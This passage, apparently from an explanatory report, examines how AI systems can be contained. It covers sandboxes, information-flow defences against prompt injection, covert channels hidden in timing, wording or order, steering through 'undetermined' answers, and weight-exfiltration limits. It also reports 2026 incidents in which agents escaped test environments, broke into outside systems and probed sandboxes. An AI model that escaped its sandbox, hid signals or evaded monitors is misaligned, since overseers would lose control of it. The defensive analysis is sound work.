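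However, the outlook has improved since 2024 for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities for this work. The proposed design, which still has to be worked out in detail and built, divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

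### Why training is harder to isolate

A server that answers questions can run the same software and weights for months, so its operators can restore a clean copy if it misbehaves. Training changes the weights constantly, and researchers often change the software too. If a model misbehaves halfway through training, operators can return to an earlier saved version, but they lose the work done since then and may not know when the fault began.

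Training also involves many machines. Babcock and colleagues expected advanced systems to run on clusters of networked computers with no internet connection. Each computer would need its own trusted program to enforce the rules, and they knew of no sandbox designed for this. An air gap around the whole cluster leaves the connections between its computers open. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that some monitoring techniques from ordinary office networks may not work at the data volumes AI requires, and that stopping a run to investigate is expensive because of the lost computing time.

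The volume of data becomes a bigger problem when the machines are in different buildings. Two sites training the same one-terabyte model and exchanging an update of that size every ten seconds would need a connection that carries 800 billion bits a second in each direction. The bridge server, by contrast, needs to send only one word per design. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a "weight enclave" in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

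They admit that this might make training across several sites infeasible. One speculative alternative is for the sites to exchange updates once a day by delivering storage drives. In the example above, each delivery would replace 8,640 exchanges, so developers would need quite different training methods.

Finally, training needs large amounts of material from outside. The draft standard requires staff to hold incoming data in a separate area until software and human reviewers have checked it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. By contrast, the bridge server takes in only a few drawings at a time, and the firm made those itself.

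### What isolation does for the bridge server

The bridge server is about the easiest case to isolate. With a locked room, some shielding and a switch on the wall, the firm can make it very hard for anyone to steal the model over a network, or for the system to copy itself elsewhere or operate machinery. If the operator restores the server to a clean state before each design, nothing the system did on the last job can affect the next.

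These measures can even make the answers somewhat more trustworthy. In the earlier example, the firm had to be about 68% sure that the system was truthful before its answers were worth following. Isolation raises the firm's confidence by making the model harder for a rival to tamper with. But if the model misjudges a certain kind of joint because of its training, the clean copy has the same fault, and every reset restores it. The operator then carries the wrong answer out of the locked room, as the firm has asked her to, and the bridge is no safer than if the server had been online.

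## How well do software barriers hold around an agent at work?

The bridge server can stay in its locked room because it only answers questions. Suppose the firm wants an agent that runs the stress calculations itself. The agent must install engineering software, look up steel grades on suppliers' websites and save its results where the engineers can find them. It can't do this behind an air gap, so the firm has to connect it to a network and rely on software to limit what it does there.

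### What each layer restricts

The innermost layer is usually a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts which files, networks and other programs a program can reach. The firm could limit the agent to reading the folder of drawings and writing to a results folder, so any attempt to open the payroll would fail. But the agent still shares an operating system with everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that system could give it access to the rest.

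A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system, running inside the real one. The agent can install or delete anything there without changing the computer underneath. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy write in *The AGI Containment Problem* that virtual machines can also limit network traffic and block the low-level access a program would need to rewrite firmware. They considered graphics processors a weak point because these chips share memory with the host computer but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. AI models run mainly on such chips, but a company can run the model on a separate server and put only the agent's tools inside the virtual machine.

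Two further layers control the agent's network access. An allowlist names the addresses the agent may contact, and the network blocks all others. A proxy is a program that makes the permitted requests on the agent's behalf, so it can inspect them. The firm might allowlist three steel suppliers and a software library, then set the proxy to permit downloads, refuse uploads and record everything. Neither layer can easily recognise an improper request that looks legitimate. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if the rules permit email, a plausible message can carry sensitive data out.

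None of these layers is reliable alone. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtualisation product they checked had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They recommended stacking dissimilar layers. If each of three layers independently stopped 90% of attempts, only 1 attempt in 1,000 would get through all three. But an agent skilled enough to get past the first layer is probably better than average at getting past the others, so more attempts would succeed than this calculation suggests. Babcock and colleagues therefore also wanted alarms that would let developers shut the system down before it got further.

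### Six requirements for a container

Preventing escape is only part of a container's purpose. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set six requirements:

1. The system has no unintended channels, so its developers know everything it interacts with.
2. Logs and debugging tools show the computation that really took place, and the system can't alter them.
3. Automatic checks stop the system if it misbehaves, and it can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
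4. Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. After a test, developers can return the hardware to a clean state.
6. Tests that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, can't exchange information.

In 2016, they knew of no available software that met all six, though they thought developers could build it mostly from existing parts. Web access makes the job harder. For instance, a supplier may change its page between two runs, so the same test may give different results. To prevent this, the firm would have to save the pages and let the agent read only the copies.

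Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy use a thought experiment to argue that these requirements make sense even for a system that nobody has given a reason to escape. They imagine an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip levels or run their own code. A capable system would treat such a bug as just another feature of its world. If a flaw in the surrounding software offered an even higher score, the system would have the same reason to use it, and it could end up outside the game with the score still its only aim.

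A real model has done something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached a sandbox limit, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

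A model that keeps trying after it is first blocked may test a barrier thousands of times instead of once. Even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, those chances add up, as they do in Turchin's calculation about repeated questions to an oracle.

### Every service becomes part of the boundary

The firm's agent needs more openings than its task suggests. Besides the software library and the suppliers' websites, it may have to contact a server that checks its password and another that collects its logs. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. If the agent can't reach the internet but can reach a logging server that can, it is only as confined as that server. The logging server's programmers probably planned for careless users rather than a client that might spend days probing the server for flaws.

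Suppose each service independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could exploit. With ten services, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With thirty, it is about 79%.

OpenAI's experience suggests that 5% may be far too low. After an incident in July 2026, the company reduced its models' connections but kept some to services for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI later reported that its own test agents had found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

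The firm can reduce the number of connections that cross the boundary by keeping its own copies of the services inside. For example, staff could download the engineering software once, check it and store it on a local server. The agent would then have no live connection to the public library, but it would work with older software, and someone would have to maintain the copy.

### Labelling data by its source

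An allowlist controls where the agent connects but not what it does with the data it receives. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it, and anything computed from the data inherits those labels. Researchers have applied it to AI agents mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. A supplier's page might contain text telling the agent to email the firm's drawings to a stranger.

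CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One sees the operator's request and writes a short program for the whole task before any outside text arrives. The other reads the outside text but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

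The program for the firm's task might open a supplier's page, have the second model extract the steel's strength, run the calculation and send the result to the chief engineer. An instruction hidden in the page reaches only the second model, and the program has no step for emailing strangers. But the page could still cause the second model to report a false strength, which would enter the calculation. If the firm has a certified source, it could prevent this with a policy that accepts only certified data.

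FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES hides incoming data that is less trustworthy or more confidential than what the model has already read. The model sees only a name for the hidden data and can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents. When the system combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may see the drawings, and Ben, Carla and Dev may see the costs, a report based on both can go only to Ben and Carla.

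When the model needs to know something about the hidden data to decide what to do next, FIDES lets an isolated second model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the agent to act on this answer because one bit leaves little room for a hidden instruction. This is a sensible way to stop an outsider from giving the agent a new task, but one bit is enough to mislead the agent if a page says "sound" where it should say "unsound".

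Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too strict for agents, because once an agent had read anything secret, it could do little that outsiders could observe. They settled for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops an agent from passing a secret on directly. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing, so it leaves some of Lampson's covert channels open.

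A more serious limit for containment is that Costa and colleagues assume the model is trustworthy and attacks come from outside data. If the agent decided on its own to delete the drawings, its request would carry a trusted label. The rules about who may read confidential data would still apply, so information-flow control could limit some of the damage. But it would do little to stop the agent from sending a false stress calculation to an engineer entitled to read it.

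### How many tasks still get done

Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues ran these tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and obtained the following completion rates when there was no attack:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without policy checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
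| Basic agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, the basic agent completed an average of about 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. The checks stopped every attack, whereas 152 attacks on the basic agent succeeded without them. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8% to 16%.

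Papers differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs comparably to an unprotected agent. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 of 48 tasks completed with CaMeL's policies switched on, and *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half. Differences in model and policies probably explain some of this variation.

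In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any policies, which isolates the effect of planning in advance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. This suggests that the loss will shrink as models improve, but two models are limited evidence of a trend.

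Most of the failures occurred because the program couldn't respond to what it found. If a supplier's page shows that the firm needs a second document, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw helper agents return data for the wrong machine or period, and the main program carried on. On a bridge project, the agent could then use the strength of the wrong steel in its calculations.

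Open-ended work is harder still. *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its open-ended tests because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares how other defences perform on AgentDojo tasks and on open-ended ones. A model that Meta trained to resist hidden instructions completed about 80% of the AgentDojo tasks but only 53.4% of the open-ended ones, where attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time, up from 1.9%.

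The protection can also fail when several agents work together. One agent may correctly treat a supplier's text as untrusted data, then include it in an instruction to a second agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against unprotected groups of agents and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately. When they sent instructions and data between agents by separate routes, no attack succeeded, but scores on the maintenance benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

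On the scale in *The AGI Containment Problem*, losses of this size make information-flow control a medium measure for the strongest models and a heavy one for many others. The firm might accept information-flow control for an agent that handles confidential drawings and use an unprotected agent for public data.

### The incidents of 2026

When an agent gets past a barrier, the lesson depends on why the barrier failed. The agent may have exploited a flaw, or somebody may have configured the barrier wrongly. An agent may also do harm through an opening its developers left on purpose.

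In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown bug, which makes this a breach. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the episode. So the barriers between agents had failed as well as the one around them, which violated the sixth requirement on the list.

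At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured. On 20 September, an OpenAI model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* attributes this to a misconfiguration too.

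Until the changes that followed these incidents, OpenAI deliberately gave some of its most advanced models live internet access during training. A model that contacted a real website in one of those runs had not necessarily bypassed a barrier.

Three cases are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs, but in two of them people had got settings wrong, which stronger sandbox software would not by itself correct. The cases also understate the extent of the problem. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

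### What the companies changed

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was also tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

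These measures were expensive. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The September incident led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models and to halt their other work with tools. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

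OpenAI now trains the models without live internet access. It has built an "offline world" of saved web pages where they can practise searching and browsing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents still have browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI intends to keep the models offline until better safeguards justify wider access, and considers the internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Saved pages should make tests easier to repeat, because they don't change between runs.

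OpenAI's restriction is not a complete air gap. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted the extra security would justify doing so.

The offline world is also of little use for an agent that is already doing real work. An agent can practise booking a flight on saved pages, but it needs the airline's live site to book a real one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that its arrangements are for research, where models may not have finished their safety training. For agents in use, companies still have to rely more heavily on monitoring, limited permissions and controls such as FIDES.

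Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. *The AGI Containment Problem* had proposed a similar exercise ten years earlier, in which human security researchers would play the AI system. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, got out of virtual machines and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. The company says it used the findings to strengthen its defences.

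According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that would set off an alarm. If such routes exist, containment depends on the monitors noticing an attempt and on a person or program stopping it in time.

Outside evidence about the monitors is mixed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

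### Containment in a safety case

OpenAI now uses safety cases to decide whether training and evaluation of its most advanced models can proceed securely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's safety cases include large-scale attempts by its own agents to get past the barriers, according to the company's statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

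For the bridge firm, such a case might consist of three claims: the agent is unlikely to get out of its virtual machine, the proxy would record an attempt, and an automatic switch would cut the connection before much could happen. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a test of the virtual machine doesn't measure how fast the switch works.

Failed attempts to break out are weaker evidence of security than they may appear. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, all 1,000 would still fail about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the firm can rule out only chances above about 0.3%. At 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one escape. Rare successes matter more when the firm runs thousands of agents. A new model may also try things that none of the test agents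 did.

Specialists in older safety-critical industries have also questioned how AI researchers build these arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes limitations in alignment researchers' approach and calls for more rigorous methods from established safety engineering. A safety case applies only to the system and setting it describes, so the firm has to examine the argument again if it adds a supplier to the allowlist or replaces the agent's model with a more capable one.

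## How much can a system convey through a narrow channel?

A software barrier determines which connections an agent may open, but an open connection can still carry anything from a single word to a whole library. Information theory measures this amount in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a system must choose its reply from N options, the reply can carry at most log₂ N bits.

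### Counting the possible answers

The bridge server's one-word verdict has two options, so it carries at most one bit. Twenty such verdicts allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different sequences. If the server may also reply "undetermined", each answer carries up to 1.58 bits, and twenty answers allow about 3.5 billion sequences.

| What the system may send | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
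| "Sound" or "unsound" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Sound", "unsound" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A probability from 0.000 to 1.000 | 1,001 | About 10 bits |
| Twenty answers of "sound" or "unsound" | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| A page of 2,000 letters and spaces, in any order | 27²⁰⁰⁰ | About 9,500 bits |

Ordinary English uses only part of the page's capacity. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. From their results he estimated that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, or 1,200 to 2,600 bits for the page in the table. Compression methods built on language models give a similar figure. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that these methods shrink Wikipedia text to roughly a tenth of its size, which is about 0.8 bits per character if each character normally takes eight.

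Shannon's figure is low because English is predictable. After "brid" in an engineering report, the next two letters add almost no information. But a sender doesn't have to be predictable. Someone who used the 26 letters and the space freely could put 4.75 bits into every character. An operator would notice the resulting gibberish, but part numbers, unusual names and tables of measurements also carry far more information per character than prose does. To find the most its channel could carry, a firm therefore has to count every message the channel would let through, including those a well-behaved system would never send.

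### Delays, wording and order

The one-bit count for the bridge server covers only the verdict, but the operator also sees when the reply arrives and how it is worded. If the server can choose among eight distinguishable delays, such as whole minutes from one to eight, the timing adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to each reply. If it can also phrase each verdict in four ways ("sound", "the design is sound", "no faults found", "I would build it"), the wording adds two more. Each reply can then carry six bits, which is enough for 64 different messages.

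A system can also hide information in the order of its outputs. Suppose the operator loads ten designs at once and the server can return the ten verdicts in any order. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, so the order alone can carry nearly 22 bits, more than twice as much as the verdicts themselves.

The firm can remove all of this by putting a small program of its own between the server and the screen. The program releases every reply at the same fixed time after the question. It reads only whether the verdict is positive, prints its own fixed wording, and sorts the ten verdicts by drawing number. These steps bring the batch back to ten bits, unless the server can also fail to reply, which gives it a third option for each drawing. The program can remove that option by printing "unsound" whenever the time runs out, though this rejects some good designs.

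Some answers have no natural order to restore. If the firm asks for five suitable grades of steel, the server could list them in any of 120 orders, so its choice of order can carry another 6.9 bits. Shuffling the list at random removes those bits. But if the engineers want the best grade first, the order is part of the answer, and they have to accept any other information it might carry.

A hidden channel does harm only if a person or program decodes the messages sent through it. An operator who doesn't track reply times learns nothing from the delays. In Lampson's version, an accomplice program received the messages. The bridge firm uses another copy of the same model to review the server's records, and that copy could be the accomplice. A program is also much better than a person at noticing that one reply took four minutes and the next took seven.

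### Noise only slows a message down

It's tempting to rely on disorder instead of a fixed schedule. If other work on the machine makes the delays vary anyway, a deliberate pattern might get lost. Lampson had already rejected this hope in 1973, and information theory shows how much a given amount of noise achieves. If a channel carries one yes-or-no signal at a time and flips it with probability p, its capacity per signal is

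C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 0.25, so that one signal in four arrives wrong, C is about 0.19 bits. C reaches zero only when p is 0.5, where the signal is no better than a coin toss.

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, describe a channel with this error rate that sends one signal every thousand seconds. A spy who wants the answer to a secret yes-or-no question gets a first, unreliable reply after about 17 minutes. If the sender keeps repeating the answer and the spy believes whichever reply comes up more often, the spy can be 99% sure after around five hours. In a still noisier example, where the channel carries a millionth of a usable bit per second, the spy gets the answer in almost twelve days.

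Deliberate random delays have the same weakness as existing noise. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes several such measures, including "fuzzy time", in which the computer adds small random errors to the time it reports so that programs can't measure delays precisely. These measures reduce the channel's rate, sometimes by a lot. A fixed delay is better in principle because it leaves no variation to measure.

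### The price of a fixed schedule

In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner said he thought designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on a system's efficiency, but closing the covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University lecture slides, 2007). He considered giving each program a private clock that advances only with its own activity, so that it can't tell how busy the others are. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he wasn't sure this was possible, because users have a sense of time from outside the computer.

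A fixed delay makes every answer as slow as the slowest one. Suppose a system takes five minutes on average to answer, but an hour for the hardest questions. If every answer has to wait the full hour, the average wait becomes twelve times as long. The bridge firm may not mind, since it won't start construction the same day, but a company selling a chat service would lose its customers.

Sharing a machine with other programs gives an AI system more channels. On the website Multicians, an engineer who worked with Multics, an early operating system for many simultaneous users, recalls a colleague demonstrating a timing channel to him. The engineer concluded that any resource that programs share as they need it is a channel, because one program can detect when another makes it wait. To close the channel, the operating system has to reserve a fixed share for each program, whether or not the program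 uses it. A server that runs only the AI system avoids this problem, but its owner pays for its idle hours.

The US Department of Defense (1985) accepted slow leaks in its criteria for judging secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits a second "high" and describes channels below 1 bit a second as acceptable for most uses. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

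These thresholds were based more on the equipment of the time than on the value of secrets. The guideline chose 100 bits a second because many terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it leaked data as fast as a terminal could print. Millen traces the figure to teletypes that had nearly vanished by the time he wrote. He adds that a 512-bit encryption key may be an organisation's most valuable information. At the acceptable rate of one bit a second, the key would leak in under nine minutes. In a day, the same channel could carry 86,400 bits, or about forty pages of efficiently compressed English.

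Proctor and Neumann go further and argue that a low rate rarely justifies tolerating a channel. They make an exception for facts that stop being secret quickly, such as the position of a moving unit, if the leak takes longer than the secrecy lasts. But if a single yes-or-no answer could do the damage, a tolerable rate would have to be extremely low. They wanted designers to stop running secret and less secret work on the same processor, and to share only specially built disk drives and network equipment. Millen reports that nobody built their system. He also reports that specialists had long asked whether anyone had ever really tried to exploit a covert channel, and that Bob Morris answered yes at a workshop.

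### Restricting the system to a few answers

Several writers have proposed limiting what an AI system may say. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy sets out a scale of communication from unrestricted speech to none at all. The levels in between are, in order, text of limited length, multiple-choice answers, and a choice of "yes", "no" or "unable to answer". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider similar limits in *Thinking inside the box*, including an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

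A system that can reply only with one word from a fixed list has almost no room to argue for its release. The operator can also decide before asking how she will respond to each possible reply.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also raise the objection that their own proposal could let a system steer research by using "undetermined" over many questions. Suppose the bridge firm is looking for a new type of joint and asks about twenty candidates, one at a time. The system could settle all twenty questions, but it replies "undetermined" to nineteen and "yes" to one, so the firm spends its research budget on that joint. Picking one joint out of twenty takes only 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of the nearly 32 that twenty three-way answers can carry.

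This kind of steering is hard to catch. The single "yes" may be true, and the firm can't show that the other replies were dishonest without knowing what the system could work out. The firm could remove the "undetermined" option, but then a system that doesn't know would have to guess, and the firm couldn't tell its guess from a finding. Limiting how often the system may use the word causes a milder version of the same problem.

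How much a few bits can do depends on what the receiver already knows. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among a million, but only if the person asking can already describe all of them. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with two AI models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming. It could then ask ten yes-or-no questions of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from the same company, and revise its work. Of the problems that Haiku first got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% on the easier sets and 7% to 38% on the harder ones with these ten bits of help. A full answer from Opus would have taken thousands of bits.

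The result sounds alarming for anyone who hopes to contain a system with one-word replies, but much of the improvement didn't come from Opus. The researchers repeated the experiment with Haiku answering its own questions, so that no outside knowledge came in at all:

| Problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus could solve | Corrected with Haiku's own answers | Corrected with Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|
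| School arithmetic word problems | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming | 36.4% | 37.9% |

The ten bits from Opus added about nine percentage points in geometry and four in arithmetic. In algebra and competition mathematics, Haiku did slightly better alone, although some of these differences are small enough to be chance. So the experiment is fairly weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much skill. Haiku seems to have chosen its questions badly. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, Haiku corrected 51.5% of the programming problems, but those questions also contained some of Opus's knowledge.

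For the bridge firm, the value of a short answer, and the harm it can do, therefore depend heavily on the question. An engineer who asks whether one particular weld will crack has already narrowed the problem enough for a single bit to answer it. If she asks for software one bit at a time ("is the first bit a 1?"), she will eventually receive a whole program, and the restriction to yes or no will only have slowed its delivery. A one-kilobyte program would take 8,000 such questions.

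### Copying the weights

A channel's speed matters a great deal when the data to be contained is large. The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, and running a stolen copy requires nearly all of them. Sending a terabyte takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes more than three years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that the size of model weights makes them unlike most secrets, such as emails or source code. A developer might be able to cap the total data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out, while customers still received their answers.

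Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early version of this idea in use. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. If traffic rises unusually, security systems can block it. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures it introduced. It expected the rates to become low enough "over time" to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. It also found that imposing a limit forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and regarded the limits as a step towards that.

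A popular service has to send out a lot of data, which makes a strict upload cap hard to impose. A cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows less than a gigabyte a day, while customers of a large AI company may receive hundreds. If they receive 300 gigabytes of text a day, a cap at that level would let a thief take a terabyte of model weights in a little over three days. Because text is so predictable, the company could compress it to about a tenth of its size before sending it and lower the cap to match, which would stretch the theft to about 33 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts upload limits among the most effective defences, but if a thief could also shrink the weights tenfold, the theft would again take about three days.

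An attacker who stays under the cap could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a team that includes an Anthropic employee, studies this case. A language model usually has many acceptable ways to continue a sentence and picks among them at random. An attacker who controls the server can use those picks to encode a hidden message while the reply still reads normally, and the best methods carry almost as many bits as the randomness allows. If the service sends out a terabyte a day, an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

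Their defence relies on the fact that a computer's random picks can be reproduced from a starting number, called a seed. A second, isolated server can run the same model on the same question with the same seed, and should choose nearly the same words. Small differences in hardware cause a few mismatches, so the checker measures how unlikely each word was and raises an alarm when the reply differs too much from what the model would be expected to write. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what it had been, so a theft that had taken one day would take more than 200. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger than any the researchers tested.

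This check is designed to catch somebody tampering with the server. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no defence if the model itself is meant to reveal the weights. The limitation is wider for containment, because a model that chose its words to carry a message would choose the same words on the second server, and the two replies would match.

A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), gives operators a test they can run after every reply without false alarms accumulating. The test quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed. Some attackers who accounted for the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token (a word or piece of a word) stayed undetected for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens carries 30 hidden bits. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 billion replies, while leaking Millen's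 512-bit key would take 18.

A limit on capacity therefore works well against the theft of weights. The weights are very large, a partial copy is of little use, and a lower rate gives the company more time to notice the theft. The limit does much less against bad advice, because a server limited to one word a month could still falsely answer "sound".

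## What can the system be kept from knowing?

A second group of engineers protects the bridge firm much less if the system can predict which faults they will miss. To predict this, the system needs information about the engineers, such as the firm's old inspection reports.

A system's inputs therefore matter as well as its outputs. A system with no information about its operators has little basis for choosing words that would influence them, and one with no information about its barriers has to look for weaknesses by trial and error. The input channel can also usually carry much more information than the output channel. The bridge server returns one bit per design, but a five-megabyte file of drawings can bring in up to 40 million bits.

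### Withholding sensitive subjects

The simplest method is to withhold information that might help the system misuse its position. Babcock and colleagues give as examples personal details about the researchers; books on psychology, negotiation, selling and computer security; and manuals for the system's own hardware and software. They add that a somewhat more sophisticated system could learn about people from novels, or about its surroundings from physics and engineering texts.

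Security specialists usually distrust defences that fail once an attacker learns about them, because secrets in a widely used product tend to get out. Babcock and colleagues think secrecy is more practical in containment, since the researchers control everything the system learns from. But a system that can run experiments may discover information the researchers withheld.

Ordinary data can also include sensitive facts. The bridge drawings might carry the chief engineer's name, a phone number and a comment that someone checked the foundations in a hurry. Babcock and colleagues suggest a content filter to catch these details, although researchers would still have to judge what to share. The firm could go further and reduce each drawing to a list of dimensions, materials and loads.

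This works because a bridge can be described almost entirely without mentioning people. Even where people's behaviour affects the design, a number can often represent it. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in 2000 because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its sway and made the sway worse. An engineer could give the server the resulting sideways force without explaining why people walk that way.

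An economic adviser can't work under the same restriction. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system whether a tax cut would lead households to spend more. The answer depends on how people respond to uncertainty, what they think is fair and whether they believe official promises. A system that can forecast household spending from these factors also has some ability to predict how a minister will react to its forecast. The ministry can hide the minister's name and diary from the system, but the system needs general knowledge of how people behave to give a useful answer.

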